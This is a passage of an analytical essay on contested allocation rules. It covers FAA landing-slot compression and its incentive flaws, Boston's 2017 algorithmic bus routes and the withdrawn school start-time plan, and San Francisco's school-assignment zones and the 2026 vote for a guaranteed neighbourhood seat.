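Compression fills slots without accounting for the cost of delays. It treats a plane with 300 passengers, many of them with connections, the same as a nearly empty one. A more ambitious coordinator would ask airlines for the cost of each flight's delay and look for trades that help everyone.

Schummer and Abizada (2012) proved in *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* that any rule that is both Pareto efficient and individually rational will sometimes reward an airline for misstating its delay costs, and sometimes for deliberately delaying a flight or hiding an empty slot.

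Their proof for delay costs uses five slots. Airline B has flights in slots 1 and 5, and airline A has flights in slots 2, 3 and 4. Each slot of delay costs B 1 for its first flight and 3 for its second, and costs A 4, 4 and 3 for its three flights. Given when the flights can land, only two schedules are Pareto efficient and leave neither airline worse off:

| B's slots | A's slots | B's gain | A's gain | Total |
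|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1, 3 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 2 and 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Whichever schedule the rule chooses, one airline can gain by misreporting its costs. If the rule chooses the schedule with a total gain of 6, B can claim that delaying its first flight costs 2 per slot instead of 1. That schedule would then appear to leave B worse off by 1, so the rule would have to choose the other one. B would gain 1 more, and the total gain would fall by half. If the rule instead chooses the schedule that B prefers, A can force the opposite switch by understating the cost of delaying one of its flights.

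The person at the front of a queue faces the same temptation, except that the payment is in money rather than slots. Schummer and Abizada think their result partly justifies the FAA's practice of not asking airlines for their delay costs.

They also propose rules that give up some efficiency for better incentives. These rules adapt the Gale–Shapley matching procedure by offering each slot first to its owner, who keeps it or lets it pass to another airline. Each airline then arranges its own flights in its slots. No flight waits while a slot it could use stays empty, and an airline never gains by postponing a cancellation. If an airline cancels a flight, every remaining flight lands at the same time or earlier, which Compression does not guarantee.

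But these rules still sometimes reward an airline for delaying a flight on purpose. Schummer and Abizada proved that no rule can avoid this if it respects the airlines' starting positions and works with the information the FAA now collects. This is consistent with Schummer and Vohra's earlier proof that airlines can't gain by lying about landing times, because that proof counts an airline as better off only if at least one of its flights lands earlier and none lands later. Real airlines will delay a small plane to speed up a large one, so Compression's protection against lying is weaker than the earlier proof suggests.

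### What the airlines' claims cost passengers

Ball and Vossen used data from Logan airport to test a system in which airlines could offer to trade two slots for two others. An airline might accept a later slot for one flight to get an earlier slot for another. When airlines wanted as many flights as possible to be less than 15 minutes late, these trades came very close to the best result for the system as a whole. When they wanted to minimise passengers' delay, the trades still improved substantially on Compression but fell well short of the best result.

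The reason is that several small carriers at Logan mostly flew small planes. They had the right to keep their slots, and trading slots alone gave them no reason to let a larger plane go first. Here the entitlement does cause harm, mostly to passengers on other airlines. But Schummer and Vohra cite a comparison with five alternatives in which ration-by-schedule minimised one form of inequity among both airlines and passengers.

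Ball and Vossen suggest that payments could persuade small carriers to move, but airlines have avoided such a market. Schummer and Vohra summarise several practical objections, including that small communities could lose flights to higher bidders and that airlines might hold slots back to sell them. Airlines would also reveal how much each landing was worth to them. Holding slots back would be a particular problem because the 1998 rules succeeded by encouraging airlines to release them early.

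### Optimising several airports at once

Schedule order also doesn't account for where a plane goes next. Suppose two flights are due to land four minutes apart. The earlier plane is finished for the day, but the later one must then fly to a second congested airport. Swapping them would delay the earlier flight by four minutes but could save the other plane four minutes at each airport, a net saving of four minutes. The swap would not happen under ration-by-schedule, which treats each airport separately.

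Bertsimas and Gupta (2016), in *Fairness and Collaboration in Network Air Traffic Flow Management*, built an optimisation program that can make such swaps while limiting unfairness. It counts every "reversal", in which a flight lands ahead of one scheduled before it, and measures "overtaking", the time between the two landings. In the four-flight example, the old rule let both C and D land ahead of A, producing two reversals and 8 + 4 = 12 minutes of overtaking. Compression produces one reversal and 4 minutes of overtaking.

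The program controls both quantities, so a coordinator can decide how far to depart from the schedule to reduce delay. Airlines can then trade slots with one another. Bertsimas and Gupta tested this on six days of national data and found a trade-off between fairness and efficiency. They solved problems with up to 25 airports in less than 30 minutes.

Counting reversals turns a yes-or-no entitlement into something a coordinator can adjust. But a total of 12 minutes could be spread across several airlines or fall entirely on one, and that airline would probably care more about its own share than about the total. The Logan results also suggest that small carriers would be most likely to lose if the program gave large planes more weight.

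### Practice in the United States and Europe

Schummer and Abizada still describe Compression as the FAA's method in the 2017 version of their paper. *Ground Delay Program (GDP)*, a guide from the business aviation association NBAA, describes the same basic arrangement, in which flights are assigned departure times to regulate when they arrive.

European airports have less need for this kind of reallocation. Ball (2015) explains in *Collaborative Decision Making* that nearly all of them limit scheduled flights, generally to the number they can handle in bad weather. Europe's main shortage is of airspace. US airports schedule more flights than they can land on a bad day, so they more often have to decide which flights must wait. The European approach avoids many disputes over those decisions, but it presumably leaves some landing capacity unused in good weather.

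Researchers continue to propose more efficient allocations, and some explicitly aim for fairness across airlines. These proposals face practical obstacles as well as objections about entitlement, so they could go unused even if every airline liked the results. *A Sequential Planning Framework for the Operational Reality of Interacting Air Traffic* (2025) argues that assigning delays to individual flights typically requires deep changes to old systems, along with testing and certification. Traffic managers also think in terms of rates and counts, so they would find a flight-by-flight plan hard to check.

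Machine learning may be easier to introduce into ground delay programs through weather and capacity forecasts. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025) combines learned forecasts of airport capacity with a planning method that allows for forecast errors. A better forecast changes how many slots there are and how long planes wait, but doesn't have to change which airline owns each slot, so the FAA could adopt better forecasts without reopening the agreement on schedule order.

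## Boston's school start times: one team, one plan accepted and one withdrawn

In 2017, software from a single team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced new bus routes and new start times for Boston's school district. The bus routes left people's claims alone, as better forecasts do in air traffic, because they didn't change school hours. The district was still using the routing software two years later. The new start times would have affected people's claims by changing the hours at 105 of the city's 125 public schools, and the district withdrew the plan 15 days after publishing it.

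### A timetable from 1990

A Boston school bus can serve up to three schools in a morning if they start at different times. A 1990 policy therefore divided the schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. According to *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), the policy also required the groups to trade times every five years. Nobody enforced this, and most schools still had their 1990 times in 2017. Any claim families felt they had to those times therefore came from 27 years of practice rather than from the policy.

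By 2017, about 74 percent of Boston's high-school students started before 8:00. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later, because puberty shifts the body clock and makes it hard for teenagers to fall asleep early. For younger children, the problem was late dismissal. Nearly half of the schools had recently lengthened their day by 40 minutes, and a third of elementary students now finished after 4:00 p.m. The district spent more than a tenth of its $1 billion budget on buses.

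Boston had already tried a voluntary approach. In *A National Roundup*, Gewertz (2007) reported that the School Committee, the district's governing board, would let ten high schools choose a start time between 7:45 and 8:30. Most high schools then started at 7:20. The voluntary approach evidently didn't spread far. In *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), Boston Public Schools later told the committee that the bus system was too interconnected to change times at a few schools at a time.

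### The new bus routes

In the winter of 2016, the district launched a national competition for a better way to plan bus routes and start times. The winners were Dimitris Bertsimas, who also worked on the air traffic program in the previous section, and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin. Until then, ten employees had spent thousands of hours drawing routes by hand, according to Route Fifty (2019). The team's method has four steps:

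1. Assign each student to a stop within walking distance, using as few stops as possible.
2. For each school, link the stops into bus trips in several different ways, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides.
3. Choose one of these plans for each school, so that as many buses as possible can go on to serve another school.
4. Work out a full schedule for each bus.

The third step produces most of the improvement. A plan that uses the fewest buses for one school may have trips too long for any of those buses to reach the next school in time. In tests on invented districts, having a choice of two plans per school instead of just one reduced the number of buses by 20 percent.

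Bertsimas and colleagues found that 530 buses could replace the 650 in the hand-drawn plan. To ease the transition, the district removed only 50 of the 120 spare buses in the first year, and saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. But WGBH's *What back to school looks like to Mayor Walsh and Superintendent Chang* (2017) reported that dozens of drivers lost their jobs and that officials expected some buses to be more crowded. MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* gives the saving as $3 million to $5 million and notes that it is hard to measure exactly because enrolment and students' needs also change.

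### How the model chose start times

With start times, the district had to decide what counted as a good result. Its consultations produced four main goals: start more high-school students after 8:00, let fewer elementary students out after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special-education students, and save money on buses to spend in classrooms. It also wanted to do all this equitably. The model looks for the timetable with the lowest total cost,

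w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

Each C measures how badly a timetable does on one goal, and each w is the weight the district gives that goal.

Planning every bus route for every possible timetable would take far too long, so the model estimates bus costs from pairs of trips. A pair scores −1 if a bus can begin the second trip as soon as it finishes the first. The score rises to 0 as the gap approaches a set limit. With a 30-minute limit, a 10-minute gap scores −2/3. A timetable with many negative scores lets schools share buses.

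For equity, the model can average how undesirable the start times are in each of two groups of schools, such as those in richer and poorer neighbourhoods, and square the difference. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.16. Halving the gap cuts the penalty to 0.04. Because of the squaring, narrowing a large gap reduces the penalty more than narrowing a small gap by the same amount.

To find a good timetable, the program picks a school, gives it the best time available while the others stay fixed, and repeats this until no single change helps. It then starts again from other random timetables and keeps the best result.

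An invented example shows why elementary schools ended up with early starts. Suppose a high school starts at 7:30, an elementary school starts at 8:30, and the same ten buses serve both. A plan gets 1 penalty point for each bus and 6 for starting the high school before 8:00.

| Timetable | Buses | Early high school | Total | Total with 4 points per changed school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school 7:30, elementary 8:30 (current) | 10 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
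| High school 8:30, elementary 7:30 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Both 8:30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 24 |

The model would swap the two schools' start times, because this gives teenagers a later start without adding a bus. The earlier start leaves the elementary school worse off, but none of the district's four main goals directly discourages early starts for small children.

The last column adds a penalty for changing a school's hours, and the current timetable then ranks first. Bertsimas and colleagues list such a penalty among the options they explored with the district, but it was not one of the four main goals. The model could therefore have given families' existing hours whatever weight the district chose.

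The team also tried to give people the times they wanted. In a survey, parents and staff rated every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, and they generally preferred times between 8:00 and 8:30. But starting more schools in the same half hour leaves fewer chances to reuse a bus. Bertsimas and colleagues found that each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. Parents also disagreed within schools. At one elementary school that started at 7:30, only 17 percent chose that time as their favourite, yet no other time would have pleased everyone. The district gave up on maximising satisfaction and focused on its broader goals.

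### Fifteen days in December

On December 6, 2017, the School Committee unanimously approved a policy that future start times should serve these goals. The district published the new time for each school the following evening.

The plan would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 percent. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a joint account by the district and the MIT team, reports a median change of one hour and a saving of $12 million a year, on top of the savings from the new routes. Bertsimas and colleagues mention savings of up to $18 million, and Sparks (2019) reports $20 million in *Less Costly, More Equitable Bus Routes Possible, But Lack Political Will*.

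Some schools faced much larger changes than the median. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* reported that 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier and five would open at least two hours later. At Mendell Elementary School, dismissal would move from 4:10 to 1:55. Patrick Banfield, an attorney with a five-year-old there, said the extra after-school care could cost parents thousands of dollars.

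The Henderson School's start time would move from 8:30 to 7:15. The school teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other students from kindergarten to twelfth grade, and the district had promised to make exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students. One three-year-old there had a feeding tube and travelled with a nurse, and the family needed almost two hours to leave the house. The Henderson was also a high school, so parents could not see why the district was moving it earlier. Families could transfer to another school or ask for a letter to show an employer, but the district did not offer to recalculate a single school's time.

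A petition against the plan gathered more than 4,500 signatures within three days and eventually nearly 9,000. On December 13, protesters filled a School Committee meeting. The plan also had supporters, including many high-school students and their parents. One Henderson parent was delighted that her three children would be home earlier and expected other families to adjust.

Two days later, Superintendent Tommy Chang paused the plan and invited families to ten public meetings, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered*. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, threatened to vote against the school budget if the district went ahead. On December 22, Chang withdrew the new times. In his letter, reproduced in *Read Boston superintendent's letter* (2017), he conceded that the new times had disrupted family schedules more "than we intended".

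### Two views of what was fair

Officials and the modellers argued that the old times were themselves unfair. Bertsimas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between a neighbourhood's household income and its average elementary start time, so children in richer areas generally started later. Route Fifty reports that 10 percent of white students started before 8:00, compared with 30 percent of black students. According to WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*, Chang referred in the letter to "institutional inequities" in the existing times.

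The district's analysis also suggests that white students would have gained on average too, rather than simply losing good start times to black students. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, summarises the analysis in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. Under the old times, 39 percent of white students started between 8:00 and 9:00, and they were the only group for whom this was the most common slot. Under the plan, about 54 percent of students in every major racial group would have started in that hour. Students at particular schools would still have lost out, which the group averages don't show.

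Members of the MIT team noticed that most of the critics at the School Committee meeting came from wealthier parts of the city, and these families may have been defending an unfair advantage. The Boston branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan and called it "shameful". It argued that parents of colour more often had low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, so they would find it harder to collect a child at 1:15 or 1:55 or to pay for care until the evening. *5 questions about Boston's plan* quotes a parent's calculation that after-school care for two children cost more than $700 a month at one YMCA, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

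These two arguments are compatible. Officials compared the start times each group would get, while the NAACP considered how hard it would be for each group to adjust. Even if the changes were spread evenly across income groups, they would be harder on a parent who can't leave work early or pay for a sitter.

The model had little information about what poorer families wanted. Survey response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students, and Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether richer and poorer families wanted different times for their younger children. Nobody seems to have surveyed families after the new times were published, so both sides were partly guessing when they spoke for poorer families. If the old times were unjust, it is also debatable whether the people who benefited from them had a claim worth respecting. That general question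 belongs to the later discussion of how a coordinator can gain acceptance.

Another complaint was about how the district had consulted parents. In a Bay State Banner opinion piece, the Boston Education Justice Alliance accepted that most parents at the district's meetings had supported later high-school starts, but objected that the district had never asked them whether they would support earlier elementary starts in return. The survey did ask parents to rate times as early as 7:00, so the district knew those times were unpopular, but it apparently didn't ask about the trade-off.

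### Why the routes lasted and the start times didn't

The two plans asked very different things of families:

| | Bus routes | Start times |
|---|---|---|
| Change for families | New routes, with the same average ride | New school hours, with a median change of one hour |
| Most visible losers | Laid-off drivers and students on crowded buses | Families at 17 schools opening at least two hours earlier |
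| Scale | 50 of a possible 120 buses removed | 105 of 125 schools changed at once |
| Notice | A few months at most | About nine months |
| Outcome | Kept | Withdrawn |

Too little notice and consultation can't fully explain the different outcomes, because the start times had more of both than the new routes. The district surveyed about 8,500 parents and staff and held 17 meetings before the vote on start times, whereas no comparable consultation seems to have preceded the new routes. But people could discuss only general goals at those meetings. A parent who favoured more sleep for teenagers couldn't have known it would mean a 7:15 start for a five-year-old. Families could see their own school's time only after the committee had voted.

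Families probably also felt entitled to different things under the two plans. Most parents expect a bus to collect their child and arrive on time, and few care which streets it takes. The new routes gave most families about as much as they felt owed, so in the first section's condition for complying, v was close to r and the felt loss was small. Drivers did lose something they could reasonably have regarded as theirs, but there were only dozens of them. A start time, however, affects when parents work, who looks after the children and whether one adult can get them all to school.

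The Mildred Avenue School in Mattapan provides some of the best evidence that families wanted to keep existing hours as well as avoid early ones. The plan would have moved its start time from 7:30 to 9:30, and most of its staff and parents objected, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Outcry over start times at BPS meeting in Mattapan*. A teacher said the change felt like a punishment. Wu also judged changes against current start times, arguing that no school's should move by more than an hour from one year to the next. The plan would have exceeded that limit at no more than half of the schools.

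But parents have practical reasons to defend existing hours. Boston parents choose from a list of schools, so some at Mildred Avenue had probably picked it partly because 7:30 suited them. Others had arranged jobs and child care around that time. Both groups would be worse off after the change even if they didn't feel entitled to the old hours. A family new to Boston might have been happy with 9:30, just as the photocopying shop's replacement worker could accept $7.

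It is also uncertain whether the plan was efficient. The model counted the cost of buses, but MuckRock notes that the plan did not consider whether parents could get to work or manage several children's schedules. After-school care at one elementary school cost $325 per child per month, or $3,250 over a ten-month school year. If about 3,700 more children had needed care at that price, their parents would have spent the $12 million that the district expected to save. This calculation leaves out the plan's large benefits for teenagers, and families whose children would finish later might have spent less on care. Still, a timetable can look efficient because the model doesn't count the costs it moves to other people. Parents who objected on these grounds were pointing out costs the model had missed, as well as defending an entitlement.

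The district could have learned more by testing a milder plan. The Regulatory Review suggests that rerunning the model with more weight on stability, at least for families with children at different schools, might have won more support but made the plan somewhat less equitable. In the invented example, any penalty above 3 points per changed school would keep the current timetable. In a real district with 125 schools, a moderate penalty would probably prevent some changes and allow others. The district had already done something similar with its bus routes, where it took less than half of the reduction the software had found.

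Nobody tested this in Boston, and the episode has no comparison group. The start-time plan combined larger changes, more obvious losers, a late announcement and a broken promise about medically fragile students. Any one of these might have been enough to make the city withdraw it. People were also angry that a computer had produced the times, and some carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". But the same team's software had drawn the bus routes, so distrust of algorithms alone can't explain the different outcomes.

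### What happened afterwards

The district kept working with the MIT team on buses. By 2019 it was running the routing software each summer and adjusting the results by hand during the school year. Buses were still often late, and a new superintendent, Brenda Cassellius, promised a full review of school transport. In September 2026, *Parents, students approach Boston's first day of school with excitement* (Adame and Hassan, 2026) still described late buses as a perennial issue.

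Chang had left open the possibility of changes in later years, but Route Fifty reported in August 2019 that Boston had made no sweeping ones. Chang resigned in 2018, partly because of the failed plan, according to Scharfenberg's *Computers Can Solve Your Problem. You May Not Like The Answer*. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a paper on interactive optimisation that Martin co-wrote, attributes the plan's failure to people feeling excluded from the process.

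The modellers are well informed, but they have an interest in blaming the process rather than the model. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* reports that Bertsimas founded a company that was discussing similar software with almost 30 school districts.

Delarue and Martin got another chance to test their explanation in late 2020, when San Francisco's school district asked for help with its start times. They worked with Zhen Lian to build a spreadsheet tool that let officials set their own conditions and compare thousands of good timetables. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, reports that schools had started at up to 18 different times. The district settled on three and saved about $5.5 million a year. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority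 approved in a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary-school families and staff a year later.

This fits the view that people accept a timetable more readily when those who know the schools help to shape it. But San Francisco differed from Boston in at least two other ways. A new California law required later start times, so the district could not have kept its existing schedule for long. The pandemic had also moved students online, which had already interrupted the routines that a new timetable would disrupt and created what Delarue calls a "clean slate". Families had less of a baseline to defend, so it is hard to tell how much the spreadsheet helped.

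Other districts are still making the change slowly. *Are schools hitting snooze on an easy academic boost?* (Valley, 2026) describes how the Las Vegas area moved most high schools from 7:00 to 8:30 in 2026. Parents and students raised many of the same objections as in Boston, but the district went ahead. In exchange, middle schools had to start 30 minutes earlier, at 7:30 instead of 8:00, whereas some of Boston's younger children would have had to start more than two hours earlier.

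## San Francisco's school places: from optimised zones to a guaranteed seat nearby

Around the time it asked for help with start times, the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) was also planning a new way to decide which school each child attends. Researchers at Stanford University helped design a plan that would have limited families to the schools in their part of the city, and the school board approved it in December 2020. The district never implemented it. In October 2026 the board voted to develop a different policy that would guarantee every child a seat near home.

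### How the lottery works

Families can currently apply to any elementary school in the city. Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues (2022), in *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District*, describe how about 5,000 children a year compete for kindergarten places in 159 programs at 72 schools. Since 2019 the district has used the Gale–Shapley procedure, which is strategy-proof:

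1. Each family ranks as many programs as it likes, and every child applies to their first choice.
2. Each program provisionally accepts the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected children apply to their next choice. They can displace a child with lower priority whom the program had provisionally accepted.
4. When nobody has any applications left to make, the places become final. Children without a place get a seat at the nearest school with room.

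Siblings of current students have the highest priority. Children from the areas with the lowest test scores come next, followed by those who live in the school's own attendance area. Random numbers break ties.

Living next door to a school therefore doesn't guarantee a place there. Suppose a popular school has 44 seats, and siblings and children from the low-scoring areas take 25 of them. If 40 children from the attendance area want the other 19, fewer than half of them get in, and nobody from elsewhere does.

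About 80 percent of families typically receive one of their top three choices, according to SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025). Yet families told the district that the process was complicated and stressful, and left them not knowing for months which of the 72 schools their child would attend. They also disliked the long trips across the city. The children in each attendance area are spread across 27 schools on average.

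The district had its own reasons for wanting a change. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) reports that the lottery had failed to produce diverse classrooms, largely because families' preferences were segregated by race and income. Better-off families also ranked more schools, averaging 14.2 in neighbourhoods where fewer than half of students qualified for free or reduced-price lunch, compared with 5.7 elsewhere.

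### Drawing the zones

In 2018 the board asked for a new system that would provide diverse schools, predictable places and short distances from home. The Stanford team joined the project in 2019 and wrote a program that combined the city's 58 attendance areas into larger zones. A zone's spare seats are its total seats minus its total students. The program looks for the map that leaves the most spare seats in whichever zone has the fewest.

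Each zone on the map must also be in one piece, have about as many students as the others, keep distances short and roughly match the social mix of the district. About 52 percent of the district's elementary students qualified for free or reduced-price lunch. Suppose every zone has to be within 10 points of that, between 42 and 62 percent. Two neighbouring areas with 300 students each, one at 80 percent and the other at 30, would both fail as separate zones, but as a single zone they would average 55 percent and pass.

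A mixed zone can still contain segregated schools, because different families within it may choose different schools. Allman and colleagues found that zones of four to six schools mostly reproduced the segregation of their neighbourhoods, while zones of nine to eleven let families sort themselves more. Zones of six to eight schools worked best. They also recommended reserving seats at each school for children from different kinds of neighbourhood, in proportion to their numbers in the zone.

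According to SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* (2023), the board held 11 committee meetings and 12 community workshops before approving the plan. The plan would have guaranteed every child a school in their zone, but it dropped the priority for children living in a school's attendance area. A family living next to a popular school would have had a much better idea of where their child might go, but a weaker claim to that school.

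### Four goals and no winner

Irene Lo and colleagues published the results of the project in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on November 2, 2026, three weeks after the board had voted for something else. To compare policies, the team first had to predict which schools families would choose if the rules changed. They used past applications to estimate how attractive each program is to each kind of family. In their model, the chance that a family ranks program p first is

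e^u(p) / (sum of e^u(q) over all programs q)

Here u(p) is the program's attractiveness, which depends on its distance from home, whether a sibling goes there, the language it teaches in and so on. In the 2022 draft, living in a school's attendance area adds 0.93 to u, on top of the effect of distance. This makes a family about 2.5 times as likely to put that school first as an otherwise identical one outside the area.

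The team then ran each policy 100 times with different lottery numbers and 4,772 children. The draft by Allman and colleagues gives the following averages, next to what happened in 2018–19:

| | Lottery, 2018–19 | Zones | Zones with reserves | Citywide choice with new priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to school (miles) | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.91 |
| African American, Latinx and Pacific Islander children at high-poverty schools | 29% | 24% | 11% | 11% |
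| Children with one of their top three choices | 80% | 64% | 59% | 74% |
| Children with their first choice | 61% | 37% | 34% | 60% |
| Regular programs where a child's admission depended on luck | – | 5% | 9% | 40% |

Zones with reserves and citywide choice with new priorities tied for the best result on diversity. The new priorities favoured children from disadvantaged neighbourhoods at every school. The zones kept children closest to home, but far fewer families got a school they had ranked highly than under citywide choice. Assignments under citywide choice depended much more on chance.

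The PNAS study reaches the same general conclusion. According to its abstract, which Roth (2026) quotes in *School choice in San Francisco*, zones with reserves reduce segregation and keep schools close but limit choice. Citywide choice with reserves and priority for nearby children can reduce segregation further, but makes places less predictable. No policy is at least as good as another on every goal and better on at least one.

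So the district could not use the computer to work out which policy was efficient until somebody decided how much weight to give each goal. Judged by families' stated preferences, the zones were less efficient than the lottery, because they roughly halved the share of children who got their first choice. They were better only if diversity, distance and predictability mattered enough to outweigh that loss. A family that objected to the zones might have been defending an entitlement, but might also have had different priorities.

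### Why the zones never took effect

The board approved zones in 2020 without saying where their boundaries would be. In *Extending Student Assignment Policy Timeline by One Year to 2026-27* (2022), SFUSD said it needed more time to draw maps that reflected its priorities and its decisions about schools and programs. In April 2025 the district abandoned the 2026–27 start as well, citing only "district circumstances".

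Staff gave the board a fuller explanation in August 2026. According to SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* (2026), years of work on the maps had shown that the goals conflicted and that assignment rules alone could do little for diversity. Even large zones could not guarantee every child a seat close to home unless the district also moved programs. About 40 percent of elementary seats were in citywide or language programs, which were not tied to a neighbourhood, and some areas had too few seats while others had empty ones.

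The modellers ran into the same difficulty. Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo report in *Optimization Meets Participation* that no map met all of the district's ideal conditions, such as exact racial balance between zones. They built a tool that used large language models to help people adjust the conditions and see what became possible. But even with better software, the district would have to choose between diversity and proximity, because maps with six or seven zones were best for diversity, while a map with 18 zones brought many more children within half a mile of their school.

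The district had other problems too. Enrolment fell from about 61,000 to 55,000 during the pandemic, according to *SFUSD prepares for major school reorganization* (2025) by GrowSF, a local advocacy group. GrowSF put the number of empty seats at about 14,000. Mission Local reports a week-long teachers' strike in the 2025–26 school year and a decision to postpone school closures. Redrawing boundaries makes little sense if some of the schools inside them may soon close.

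The zone plan seems to have failed mainly because the district could not carry it out. There is little sign that angry families stopped it, and without a final map, most of them could not have known which schools they would lose. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence that people reject efficient allocations.

### The vote for a guaranteed seat

On October 13, 2026, the board voted 5–2 for Option C over Option B. Both options guaranteed a place at a neighbourhood school, but Option B would have let families apply to any other school with free seats, while Option C lets them apply only to certain alternatives, such as language programs and schools that run from kindergarten to eighth grade.

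Parents had preferred Option B to Option C, the plan the board approved. *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in a district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72 percent said Option B would meet their needs and 48 percent said the same of Option C. At the meeting, parents warned that less choice could hurt lower-income families and those in the southeast of the city.

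Board members in favour argued that citywide choice helps the families with the most time and resources, while schools in poorer neighbourhoods lose students and money. One of them, Matt Alexander, said the lottery lets some families escape their local schools without solving those schools' problems. Superintendent Maria Su put more emphasis on certainty. In KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026), she said families "should not have to roll the dice".

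Parents remained sceptical after the vote. They hate the school enrolment lottery but expect to hate its replacement more, according to the headline of *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* (Boehm, 2026). Many doubt that the district will keep its promise to improve every neighbourhood's school.

### What families feel they are owed

Four in five families get one of their top three choices, yet the lottery still makes people angry. One explanation is that families feel owed a decent school, and the lottery puts that at risk. Suppose a family values a decent school at 8 and feels owed that much. The lottery gives them an 80 percent chance of a school worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of one worth 2, which averages 8.4. If every unit below 8 counts twice, as in the first section's condition for complying, the school worth 2 feels like 2 − 6 = −4, because it falls 6 short. The average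 drops to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, so the family would rather have a guaranteed place at the decent school.

Predictability also has practical value. Families apply in January and hear in March, and until then they can't easily arrange child care or decide whether to move. A parent could want an early answer for practical reasons without believing that the district owes them one. But SFUSD (2026) now treats certainty as something it owes families, and promises them a seat near home "no matter when they apply", whereas a place in a queue depends on applying early.

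A guaranteed seat anywhere in the city would satisfy families who want certainty, but not those who feel entitled to a place at their local school. The evidence that families feel this entitlement is mixed. They favoured schools in their attendance area even after the model accounted for distance, perhaps because they thought of these schools as theirs. They may also have moved to the area for the school, or wanted their children to know the neighbours. In 2011 voters narrowly rejected Proposition H, a measure in favour of neighbourhood schools, which Rice, Henderson and Hunter (2017) examine in *Neighborhood Priority or Desegregation Plans?*.

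How much families value a nearby seat also varies within the city. In some western neighbourhoods, most families rank their local school first, while in parts of the east and southeast very few do. A guaranteed local seat gives the first group what they already wanted, but offers the second a school they have been trying to avoid. At workshops in 2020 in the Bayview, a southeastern neighbourhood, families said that assignment rules would matter far less if every school were good. They felt owed a good school, which a guaranteed nearby seat does not ensure.

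The survey gives the best indication of what else people wanted. Both options offered the same certainty and the same claim to a neighbourhood school, so neither the certainty nor the claim can explain the 24-point gap between them. The main difference was that Option B included the right to apply across the city, which San Francisco families have had for decades. Perhaps they regard that right as theirs by now. But Option B also offered more choice, which most people would want whether or not they felt entitled to it.

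Some families could lose priority as well as the right to apply. Children from the areas with the lowest test scores now have priority at schools across the city, and Allman and colleagues note that the vast majority of them get one of their top choices. The district hasn't decided whether to keep any such priority. If it doesn't, the board will have taken a valuable claim from some of the families it hopes to help.

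The new rules will apply only to children who enrol in 2028–29 or later, so current students are exempt. This should reduce resentment, for the same reason that people accepted a lower wage for the photocopying shop's new employee, but some resentment evidently remains. Parents of toddlers may already have been counting on citywide choice, and others may object on behalf of families in the southeast.

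### Leaving for private schools

A family that dislikes its school place can defect by leaving. Nearly 20 percent of the San Francisco families who apply for public schools end up choosing a private or charter school, one of the highest rates of any American city, according to Allman and colleagues. (Charter schools receive public money but run independently.)

This figure overstates how many families leave because of the lottery. In 2018–19, 381 of 5,153 applicants, or about 7 percent, got their first-choice public school and still didn't enrol, so they can't have left because they missed out on it. Some had probably applied as a backup, and others may have moved away.

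For some families, though, whether they choose public school depends on getting a seat at the local one. The Nation (2024) describes a mother who wanted to move her six-year-old out of private school, but only for a seat at Sunset Elementary, near their home on the west side. The boy was fourth on the waiting list. A guaranteed seat might bring back families like this one but drive away others who don't want the school they are guaranteed.

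The best evidence on how families respond comes from Oakland, where *School Choice and Segregation* (Rothstein, Umosen and Walters, 2026) found that kindergarten applicants were more likely to stay in the district if it offered them their first choice. San Francisco's zones would have sharply reduced the number of applicants offered their first choice, so they might have led more families to leave. The simulations in the 2022 draft left out this effect because they used the same children under every policy.

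But when Rothstein and colleagues simulated giving low-income students priority at high-income schools, segregation fell substantially, with little effect on how many families stayed. A district may therefore be able to override some preferences without losing many families, depending on whose preferences it overrides and by how much.

Nobody yet knows how many families Option C would attract or drive away. In August the board asked staff for more detail on who leaves the district and why, broken down by race, income and type of school. There seem to be no figures on how many families move to other districts because of the assignment system.

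### What the board has still to decide

The October vote set a direction, and the final vote is due on April 13, 2027. Before then, the district has to draw the boundaries, choose the tiebreakers and plan how to invest in weaker schools. The board's membership may also have changed by then, since San Francisco held a school board election in November. Boehm (2026), in *Meet the school board candidates*, asked all eight candidates which option they supported.

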